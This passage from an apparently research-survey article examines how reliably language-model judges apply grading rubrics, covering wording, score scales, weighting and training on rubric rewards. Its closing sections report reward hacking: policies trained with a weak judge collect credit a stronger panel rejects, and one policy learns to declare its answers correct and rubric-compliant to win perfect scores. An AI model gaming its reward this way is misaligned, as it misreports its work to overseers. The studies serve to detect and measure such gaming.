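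On average, a judge changed its verdict between the plain and negated versions in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.1% in Korean. Between the condition and the exception, it changed its verdict in 11.0% of cases in English and 14.9% in Korean. If two criteria mean the same thing and the verdicts differ, at least one verdict is wrong, so the error rate must be at least half the rate of changes, or about 6% to 7% of verdicts. It could be much higher, because a judge that misreads both versions in the same way doesn't change its verdict.

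In one Korean case, the negated rule was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but still marked the rule as violated. Checking the judge's explanation for factual errors would not have caught this.

A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, never changed its verdict between the plain and negated English versions of the short conversations. But Claude had also written all the criteria and the constructed conversations, with no human review. If the two versions of a criterion differed slightly in meaning, a judge that noticed would be penalised for changing its verdict, and models related to Claude may interpret its sentences as intended. Even so, the results favour plain requirements. In the short conversations, judges from different companies agreed more on plain English requirements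 (kappa 0.89) than on negated ones (0.78).

### Renumbered score levels

Some rubrics use graded levels instead of yes or no, and the numbers for those levels should be arbitrary labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor", without changing the quality being judged. They then converted each reversed score $s$ back to the usual scale as $6 - s$ and compared it with the score the same judge gave under normal numbering.

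Judges' scores also vary between identical runs, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal version twice. The *deficit* is the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between a normal run and the reversed one. The table shows results for five judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries.

| Judge | Normal run repeated | Normal against reversed | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
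| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Without the repeated run, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 would look equally robust, at about 81% and 82% agreement. But Gemma almost always gives the same scores when rerun, so most of its 19% disagreement comes from the numbering, whereas most of GPT-5.4's would have occurred anyway.

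Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations and above two points in 30. It was usually smallest for criteria that a judge can check against a source, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with the article, and larger for coherence and relevance. They offer this pattern only as a hypothesis, because safety, whose criteria are fairly explicit, was also among the more affected categories.

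The deficit counts any change of score, even a uniform shift, so a judge can have a large deficit and still rank answers the same way. On BiGGen-Bench, Gemma had a deficit of 12.3 points, yet its two rankings of the systems were identical. GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29. Rankings of systems average over many answers, however, so they can hide changes that would matter for 16 answers to one prompt.

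Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the two directions. The average agreed with human ratings better than a single run did in 13 of 14 comparisons, but part of that gain comes from scoring twice. They also compared it with averaging two normal runs and with averaging two reversed runs. Across 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, mixing directions never clearly beat both. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.8 points higher with mixed directions than with two normal runs, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed runs, so the reversed scale seems to have worked better than the normal one in that case.

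### Fixing the interpretation in advance

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make scores depend less on a rubric's wording. Their system, RULERS, has a language model convert the rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 items, which the judge uses for every answer. The judge must support its decisions with quotations that a program can check. A final step uses up to 200 human-scored examples to map the results onto the human scale.

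RULERS was tested with the rubric's levels listed in reverse order and, separately, with the rubric paraphrased. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its agreement with human scores changed little between the original rubric and the two variants on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. Agreement generally varied more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric.

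The mapping to human scores may partly explain this stability. If a paraphrase makes the judge stricter towards every answer, a mapping fitted to the new scores would cancel the shift. Most competing methods had no such step in the wording test. Agreement with people can also stay level while individual scores change, if the gains and losses balance.

A single paraphrase is also a weak test, because it may change the rubric's meaning. In Hong and colleagues' example, "completely logical" becomes "flawless reasoning", and "confusing and impossible to follow" becomes "incoherent and completely lacks readability". A careful teacher might apply a different threshold for "flawless" than for "completely logical".

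In a separate comparison on one set of student essays, RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores, compared with 0.46 for a judge that read the rubric and gave one score. Adding the same mapping step to the simpler judge raised its kappa to 0.54, so the mapping explains only about a third of the gap. Removing the fixed checklist from RULERS lowered kappa to 0.68, but that figure has a standard error of 0.045, so the checklist's contribution is less certain.

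### Clarifying the criteria that judges dispute

Another approach is to find the criteria on which judges disagree and rewrite them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, automated this without human labels. Five judges applied 75 criteria to a development set, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote 23 of the most disputed criteria, adding examples where suitable ones existed. Huynh and colleagues had found that adding examples and context tends to raise agreement in any case, so the study included a control in which the same model edited 23 other criteria in the same way.

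| | Original | Disputed criteria rewritten | Other criteria rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: agreement among judges (alpha) | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval: agreement with experts (tau) | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench: agreement among judges (alpha) | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench: agreement with physicians (macro-F1) | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chat replies: agreement among judges (alpha) | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
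| Chat replies: agreement with annotators (rho) | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria clearly increased agreement among the judges, while rewriting other criteria did not. Agreement with experts barely changed (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021), though a small improvement or a small loss remains possible. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly changed. HealthBench was a weak test because only 15% of its test items involved a rewritten criterion.

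Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model had no information about which reading of a disputed criterion the human annotators meant. This could produce the result even if the rewrites were perfectly clear. If a share $s$ of judges use the annotators' reading, then on answers where two readings give opposite verdicts, two randomly chosen judges agree with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, and a judge agrees with the annotators with probability $s$. A perfectly clear rewrite raises agreement among judges to 100% whichever reading it uses, but agreement with the annotators becomes 100% if it uses their reading and 0% if it uses the other. If rewrites use each reading as often as the judges did, average agreement with the annotators is still $s$. With $s = 0.6$, agreement among judges rises from 52% to 100%, while agreement with the annotators stays at 60%.

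The researchers conclude that disagreement among judges helps identify ambiguous criteria, and that the meaning of those criteria should be settled using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to annotators.

### Removing the disputed criteria

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal but drop the disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. If all the judges agree on a criterion for $a$ of $n$ answers, its score is

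$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + a}{2 + n}$$

The strictest setting keeps criteria that score at least 0.80. It would keep a criterion with full agreement on nine answers out of ten, which scores 10/12, or 0.83, but drop one with full agreement on seven, which scores 0.67. The method needs at least three judges.

On the legal rubrics from *JudgmentBench*, this raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. This result need not conflict with the one in *Agreement Without Alignment*, because the two studies changed different things. Suppose a rubric has six clear criteria, on which judges match people 90% of the time, and four disputed ones, on which they match 60% of the time. Overall agreement is 78%. Dropping the disputed criteria raises it to 90% without changing any verdict. Rewriting them as in the calculation above leaves their average at 60% and the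 total at 78%.

The higher kappa therefore shows that the remaining criteria are easier to judge, not that the shorter rubric ranks answers better. In the tenant example, judges might dispute whether an answer clearly tells the tenant to start with a written demand, and dropping that line would leave the most important advice unscored. Chen and colleagues do not report how many legal criteria survived the filter, but at the same threshold it kept 286 of 624 criteria on one set of financial tasks and 81 of 195 on another. They also note that the ordering of legal answers within a task remained weak.

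The filter also can't detect errors that the judges share. On the legal tasks, the judges marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, compared with 47% in the human labels. How much the judges agreed with each other on a criterion in those tasks was a poor guide to how much they agreed with people (correlation 0.127). Before using this method, a developer should compare the full and filtered rubrics on pairs of answers with known human preferences, because preference accuracy would fall if the filter had removed something important.

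### A protocol for testing the wording

These studies suggest how a developer could test a rubric before training on it. Suppose the rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria that apply to every prompt, and the developer has 500 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences.

The developer first writes five paraphrases of the whole rubric. A language model can draft them using Roy and colleagues' instruction to keep the exact meaning, change the wording and structure, and add or remove no requirements. At least one version should rephrase positive requirements as negative ones. Five paraphrases produce only 50 reworded criteria, so a person can check each against the original by trying to think of an answer that would meet one and fail the other. If one wording in five causes trouble, the chance of revealing it is 20% with a single paraphrase, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

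The judge then applies each of the six versions twice to all 1,000 answers. This takes 120,000 verdicts, which would cost about $220 at the average price per call in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Repeating only the original would be cheaper but can mislead. If the judge marks a criterion as met with probability $p$ under the original wording and $q$ under a paraphrase, two runs of the original differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, two runs of the paraphrase with probability $2q(1-q)$, and one run of each with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the last figure gives

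$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (p-q)^2$$

The result is zero only if the wording makes no difference. Subtracting the original's repeat rate alone gives $(q-p)(1-2p)$, which can be negative. For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 1$ it is −0.08, so a paraphrase that changes the judge's behaviour would appear to make it more consistent than no change. In a similar check by Kim and colleagues, using both repeat rates lowered GPT-4o-mini's deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

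Invented results might look like this:

| Version | Verdicts that change on a repeat | Verdicts that differ from the original | Excess (points) | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | – | – | 70% |
| Paraphrase 1 | 4% | 6% | 2 | 70% |
| Paraphrase 2 | 5% | 7% | 2.5 | 69% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 4% | 7% | 3 | 71% |
| Paraphrase 4 | 6% | 9% | 4 | 69% |
| Negated version | 4% | 20% | 16 | 62% |

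To check whether a change in preference accuracy is more than chance, the developer counts the pairs that one version ranks correctly and the other doesn't. If these make up a share $d$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 0.10$ and 500 pairs it is 1.4 points, so the first four paraphrases are indistinguishable from the original. For the negated version, even $d = 0.20$ gives a standard error of 2 points, and the 8-point drop is four times that. The developer should find out which criteria caused the drop and have two people apply both versions to some of the same answers. If their verdicts change too, the paraphrase changed the meaning; otherwise the judge mishandles negation, and the developer should keep it out of the rubric.

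A paraphrase could also change many verdicts without changing preference accuracy, for example by making the judge stricter towards both answers in each pair. Such a change matters little for training. If a paraphrase seems to do better than the original, the developer should confirm the improvement on new pairs before adopting it, because the best of five equally good versions will score about a point higher by luck.

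The last step is to reverse each criterion with a strict negation, such as "the answer does not tell the tenant to send a written demand". Every answer meets exactly one of the two versions, so the developer can count how often the judge marks both as met or both as unmet. If each prompt had its own rubric, the same design would need 25,000 reworded criteria. The developer would have to check a sample by hand and accept that some of the unchecked ones change the original criterion's meaning.

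## Experiments that change the number of criteria and how points are added

Besides rewording a rubric, a developer can split broad criteria into narrow ones, add new criteria, or change the rule that turns verdicts into a score. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but an overall judgment also depends on how the answers fit together. A finer rubric can capture this less well, which can offset the gain from easier questions.

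### One grade or a checklist

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared holistic and analytic rubrics on two kinds of task. For instruction following, they used InfoBench, in which three experts judged five models' answers to each of 50 instructions. The experts gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether every chapter in a list has a description. The checklist score is the share of questions answered yes.

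The experts' own two scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.534, although Huynh and colleagues' results for a second judge give 0.551 for what should be the same comparison. Without ties, 0.534 would mean the two scores put about 77% of pairs in the same order. Unstable grades probably explain part of the disagreement, since all three experts gave the same overall grade to only 26% of the answers. The rest could come from qualities the checklist leaves out, or from counting every question equally.

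GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B then graded the same answers in both ways. The table gives tau between each judge and the experts.

| Judge's score | Experts' score | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Overall grade | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Checklist, one question per call | Checklist | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Checklist, all questions in one call | Checklist | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Checklist, one question per call | Overall grade | 0.474 | 0.421 |
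| Checklist, all questions in one call | Overall grade | 0.340 | 0.183 |

The last two rows are closest to a rubric reward because they compare a judge's checklist with a person's overall verdict. GPT-4o predicted the experts' overall grades slightly better with its own overall grade (0.536) than with its checklist (0.474). With 250 answers, this difference could be chance, but the results show no benefit from the checklist.

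Ties make the first three rows harder to compare. The judges' scores are averages weighted by the model's probabilities, so they rarely tie, whereas yes-or-no verdicts tie constantly. If a share $p$ of human verdicts are yes, even a judge that ranked every yes above every no would reach only

$$\tau = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.71 when half the verdicts are yes and 0.57 when 80% are. To the extent that the checklist rows compare single verdicts, 0.464 may therefore reflect better agreement than it seems to. The fall to 0.167 has no such excuse, because the human answers are the same in both rows. When GPT-4o and Llama had all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards yes.

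### Mixed results on essays

The second task was grading three sets of school essays. Trained raters had given each essay an overall grade, and different people had later scored attributes such as organization and word choice. The two rubrics don't quite match. For one set, raters were supposed to ignore spelling and grammar in the overall grade, but the later rubric includes them.

Huynh and colleagues used dominance to combine the attributes, so an essay can't win if it scores lower on any attribute. The table compares the judges with the overall human grades.

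| Judge and essay set | Overall grade | Separate attributes | Separate attributes, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, set 1 | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o, set 4 | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o, set 6 | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.644 |
| Llama, set 1 | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Llama, set 4 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Llama, set 6 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.671 |

Scoring separate attributes did better than giving an overall grade in one case out of six, or three out of six with examples and context, and never by more than 0.015. On set 1, the combined attribute scores did much worse, even though GPT-4o's scores agreed with human scores more closely on four of the five attributes than on the overall grade.

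Requiring dominance probably explains some of this. People score in whole numbers, so two essays often tie on an attribute. The judges' scores are fractional, and a lead of 0.01 on spelling is enough to stop an otherwise better essay from dominating. Such a lead would barely change a weighted sum, so these figures may understate what a rubric reward could achieve.

Adding three sample essays and some background on the grading raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 attributes across the three sets. Llama's agreement rose on set 6 but not on set 1, where it fell significantly on three of the five attributes. In instruction following, examples barely changed either judge's checklist results. The two tasks probably differ because the sample essays answered the same assignment and came with scores on the same attributes, while the instruction-following samples came with different questions.

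Both judges date from 2024, and a newer one may handle a long list in one call much better. Huynh and colleagues also reused existing human scores, so they could not ask the essay raters to grade the same essay both ways.

### Four levels of detail in medicine

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found a clearer benefit from detail. They gave several judges from the Qwen family HealthBench questions with a good and a bad answer to each, and varied the rubric:

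- no rubric, only a request for a single score
- five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 criteria that many questions share
- the criteria that physicians wrote for the particular question

The judges checked one criterion at a time, and the score was the sum of the points for the criteria met. Judges identified the good answer most reliably with criteria written for the question, and they also did better with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Judges often marked the broader criteria as met by both answers, which produced many ties, as happened with the lawyers' rubrics in *JudgmentBench*.

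The way the researchers made the answers limits what this proves. Physicians had written the good answers for HealthBench. To make the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein gave another Qwen model each question with rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to follow those rubrics. If an answer about a fever is written to satisfy criteria for a sprained ankle, it will fail the fever criteria, but it may still look fluent, complete and polite. The test shows that specific criteria detect answers to the wrong question. Like the test with perturbed answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*, it doesn't show which of two serious attempts people would prefer.

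The good answers did not score especially well on the rubric either. On a sample of 300 questions, a judge gave the physicians' answers an average of 0.366 on the physicians' own criteria. Physicians' answers scored similarly low in Zheng and colleagues' study.

How much detail helps probably depends on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that finer criteria help only when the judge can apply them reliably. In Han and Kim's study of rubric clarification, breaking criteria into lists of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among judges, by about 0.02 in alpha on both news summaries and HealthBench.

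### Longer criteria

A developer can also add detail to each criterion without adding new criteria. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (*ResearchRubrics*, 2025) tested this on 303 long research reports from three commercial systems. Experts had written 20 to 43 criteria for each prompt, many with short lists of examples in brackets, and nine annotators supplied the human verdicts. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 against those verdicts.

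| Reports from | Examples removed | Original criteria | Criteria expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Keeping the examples raised the judge's score by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Expanding the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points, to not far above the 0.5 expected from coin-flipping when verdicts are evenly divided.

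Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansion shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. This is likely, because they told the model to write a single sentence of about 100 words that kept the original content, added specific facts and examples, and supplied "any information that may be missing". A criterion that asked for a cited study might now also ask for its date, method and sample size. A judge that requires every part will reject reports that people had accepted under the shorter version, even though it may be applying the longer one correctly. The experiment shows that a rubric can stop matching its human labels when a model expands it, but it doesn't show that length itself makes criteria harder for judges to apply.

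The same study compared two verdicts per criterion with three, adding "partially satisfied". Macro-F1 fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.53 and 0.57, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of that fall is automatic, because guessing among equally common verdicts scores about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the judge's best results are about 0.52 with two verdicts and 0.35 with three, a smaller loss than in the raw scores. The three systems ranked in the same order either way.

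### More coverage and more chances of error

Adding criteria to a rubric can help it catch faults it previously missed. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports on the security of 12 invented cloud-computing systems. Because they planted the security problems and wrote the reports, they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion. With two, four and six criteria, the hand-written rubric caught 52.1%, 74.0% and 100% of the flawed reports, respectively. It passed 95.8% of the correct ones each time.

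A test on images produced similar results for preference accuracy. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), accuracy rose by 0.4 points when the number of criteria increased from one to five, by another 1.9 from five to ten, and by another 2.3 from ten to twenty. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also warns that longer lists are more likely to include redundant criteria.

However, each new criterion is another chance to fail a good answer. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, and do so independently, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct answers pass all ten. Inspecting the criteria one by one would not reveal this problem, because none of them would look obviously wrong on its own.

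Asgari and colleagues found this drawback in two human-labeled datasets. SummEdits contains conversation summaries that people marked as consistent or inconsistent with the source. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported claims in news summaries and in answers based on retrieved passages. The table shows how many good texts passed and how many bad ones the judge caught as the list of generic criteria grew.

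| Criteria | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, balanced accuracy was 84% with no criteria, 85% with three and 68% with ten. One criterion forbade inferences beyond what the source directly supports, and it alone failed about half of the good answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually takes light inference, which the annotators had accepted.

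### At most one failure

The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted a second rubric for the security reports, with about eight criteria per system, and only 5.6% of correct reports met all of them. When Asgari and colleagues kept the same verdicts but allowed each report one failure, 69.4% passed.

Allowing one failure raised the number of correct reports that passed from 2 to 25 out of 36, so 23 correct reports had failed exactly one criterion. Many of these criteria required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem. In the ten-criterion example above, allowing one failure would raise the pass rate from 60% to 91%. However, the looser rule also passes any flawed report that fails only one criterion.

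To find out which criteria do the damage, Asgari and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it together. Imagine adding the criteria to an empty rubric in random order. When all must pass, the report fails as soon as the first criterion that it doesn't meet arrives. If the report fails a set $F$ of criteria, each of them is equally likely to come first, so each criterion $j$ in $F$ gets the share

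$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|F|}$$

and the others get nothing. A share of a flawed report counts as credit and a share of a correct one as blame. Over the whole set of 108 reports, the hand-written rubric earned 60 reports' worth of credit and 1 of blame. The criteria in Claude's draft carried 34 reports' worth of blame.

When Claude Opus tried to improve the hand-written rubric over four rounds of review, it added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. When it had to keep the number of criteria fixed, the share still fell, to 72.2%, so the content of the criteria mattered as well as their number.

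The security reports are synthetic, and every judge was a Claude model. A rubric reward that adds up points would also behave differently from a pass-or-fail rule. A criterion wrongly marked as failed lowers the score only by that criterion's weight, and an irrelevant criterion that no answer meets lowers every score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. But if some answers meet the irrelevant criterion, training rewards the policy for doing something that nobody asked for.

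### One quality counted three times

Splitting a criterion also changes how much its subject counts. In the version of the tenant example where the written demand is worth 7 points, Answer B, which includes the demand, narrowly beats Answer C, which omits it but covers the evidence. The evidence criterion, worth 3 points, is whether the answer tells the tenant to gather the lease, photographs and receipts. Someone who wants simpler criteria might split it into three worth 3 points each, which would make evidence worth 9 points in total.

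| Criterion | Answer B | Answer C | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather lease, photographs and receipts | unmet | met | 3 | – |
| Gather the lease | unmet | met | – | 3 |
| Gather photographs | unmet | met | – | 3 |
| Gather receipts | unmet | met | – | 3 |
| Send a written demand | met | unmet | 7 | 7 |
| Name the body that hears the claim | met | met | 4 | 4 |
| Explain lawful deductions | unmet | met | 3 | 3 |
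| Avoid a false deadline | avoided | avoided | 5 | 5 |
| Reward for B | | | 16/22 = 0.73 | 16/28 = 0.57 |
| Reward for C | | | 15/22 = 0.68 | 21/28 = 0.75 |

C now wins, although neither answer has changed and the judge has made no mistake. If a quality with weight $w$ becomes $m$ lines that each keep that weight, and the other criteria have a total weight of $W$, its share of the rubric rises from $w/(w+W)$ to

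$$\frac{mw}{mw + W}$$

Here the share for evidence rises from 14% to 32%. With equal weights, splitting a criterion always raises its share, because each new criterion counts as much as the original did.

Giving each of the three lines 1 point restores B's lead, but the rubric still scores some answers differently than before. An answer that mentions only photographs used to get nothing for evidence and now gets 1 of the 3 points, which may be fairer. Splitting the points can also make the score steadier, since one wrong verdict now moves it by 1 point instead of 3, though this helps less if the judge tends to get all three lines wrong together.

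Real rubrics contain such overlaps. One HealthBench question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post that doesn't offer surgery. The physicians' rubric gives 10 points for saying that staff will arrange an urgent transfer and 10 for telling her to work with them on transport, and deducts 10 for failing to advise her to prepare for transfer. An answer that never mentions transfer therefore scores 30 points lower than one that does all three, on a rubric with 75 positive points. Transfer may deserve that much weight, but no single criterion shows the combined weight. Dhole and Agichtein found that models could write more specific rubrics when they saw rubrics for similar questions, but more of the criteria overlapped.

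### Choosing the weights

Better weights could undo some of this. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one under equal weights because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing. In their method, a language model compares every pair of criteria, and the one it judges more important gets a fixed multiple of the other's weight. When the comparisons conflict, the method finds the weights that fit them best. They report that these weights predicted preferences better than equal weights on six benchmarks.

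The method does not automatically correct for overlap between criteria. Three copies of one criterion would tie with each other and compare equally well with everything else, so each would get the full weight. The model is given the whole rubric and might rate the copies lower, but the arithmetic doesn't require this. Merging duplicates before assigning weights would be safer.

The effect of weights varies across other studies. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent gain from different weights or from grouping the criteria into a hierarchy. The largest improvement it highlights is 0.27 points. The weights in the Yuanbao search rubric added only 0.3 points. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops, reports a much larger effect. Scores with equal weights agreed with human preferences 82.5% of the time, and weights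 learned for each task raised this to 89.0%.

The source of the weights may explain the difference. The tests with little or no gain didn't fit their weights to human preferences, while *EcomWriteBench* learned its weights from preferences on the same tasks and tested them on new queries. Those weights can reflect what the annotators cared about, including any bias they shared. These results don't contradict the jump from 5.6% to 69.4%, because that experiment changed a pass mark, whereas these tests compare two answers under the same rule.

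No set of weights can reproduce a judgment that isn't a weighted sum of criterion scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examined 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, in which reviewers score several criteria and give an overall rating. A weighted sum predicted the overall ratings worse than every more flexible model tested, and the effect of a higher score on one criterion depended substantially on the scores for the others. Similarly, in the tenant's problem, photographs and receipts are much more useful to someone who also knows to send a written demand, but a weighted sum gives the advice on evidence the same 3 points either way.

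## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric

All the tests described so far used existing answers. Training changes the answers, so the judge and the rubric then score a kind of text that nobody has tested them on.

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain a sentence like "this covers everything you need", and that the judge wrongly gives those answers full marks but grades all the others correctly. On a sample of answers from before training, the judge is 95% accurate. If each training update raises the odds of the sentence by 10%, half of the answers contain it after 31 updates and 95% after 62. The judge is then wrong about 95% of answers, although it hasn't changed.

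A rubric can lose its accuracy in the same way. People who write thorough answers are usually careful about the facts too, so a rubric that only counts topics may rank existing answers quite well. But a policy trained on that rubric can learn to cover the topics without being careful about the facts.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On the model's answers before this training, the weak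 judge matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge matched it on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 updates, the policy answered 300 test prompts. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. Let $N_k$ be 1 for a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. With weights $w_k$, the *exploitation rate* is

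$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the whole panel rejects 39 points' worth of them, the rate is 39%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

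The rate can rise without any growth in the amount of false credit, because it also rises when real improvement shrinks. If every interval brought 40 points of false credit, the rate would be 40% alongside 60 points of real improvement and 67% alongside 20. Real improvement did stop under the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. By the panel's reading of the rubric, training with the weak judge still produced better answers than no training.

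HealthBench scores, which a different judge (GPT-4.1) assigned using physicians' criteria, showed the same pattern. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 0.319 at step 350, and it stayed close to that.

The panel's accuracy matters because its verdicts define what counts as exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel models had a macro-F1 of 79 to 81, and GPT-4o-mini had 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, had 80 in both, so on this test it was as accurate as the models that checked it. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be cases in which GPT-OSS-120B was right and the panel was wrong.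 The comparison also can't show which judges are right about answers from a policy trained to score well, because the experts labelled answers from GPT-4 models.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In the tenant example, an answer that mentions only photographs would get full credit for "gather the lease, photographs and receipts". In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the explanation the criterion required. An answer that says "some deductions are unlawful" might get credit for explaining which ones are lawful. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge credited an answer that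 was on the right topic but missed the specific point. For example, "you can take legal action" might get credit for naming the body that hears the claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Partial matches were also a common mistake on the fixed answers in RuVerBench. The policy seems to have learned to trigger ordinary judge errors more often, rather than to cause new kinds of error.

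A policy sometimes learns to exploit the rubric reward. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it on a rubric reward for science questions. The policy began to state that its answers were correct and complete. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it described the steps it claimed to have included, added that the answer met the rubric criteria, and got a perfect score. By update 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for this kind of language.

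Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct or compliant. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second policy had started with a different kind of imitation, in which the larger model corrected the policy's own drafts word by word. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. A short added instruction was enough to expose the trick, but someone had to notice the trick first. A test on the original model's answers would probably have missed it, because few of them would have claimed to satisfy a rubric.

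Checking every answer with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions. They then measured how probable the policy found each answer $o$ with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\right]$$

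Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if given the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 updates of that reward's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward ended at or near its highest value, so it gave no signal to stop. But $\Delta$ can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric it was given.

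### When the rubric prefers the worse answer

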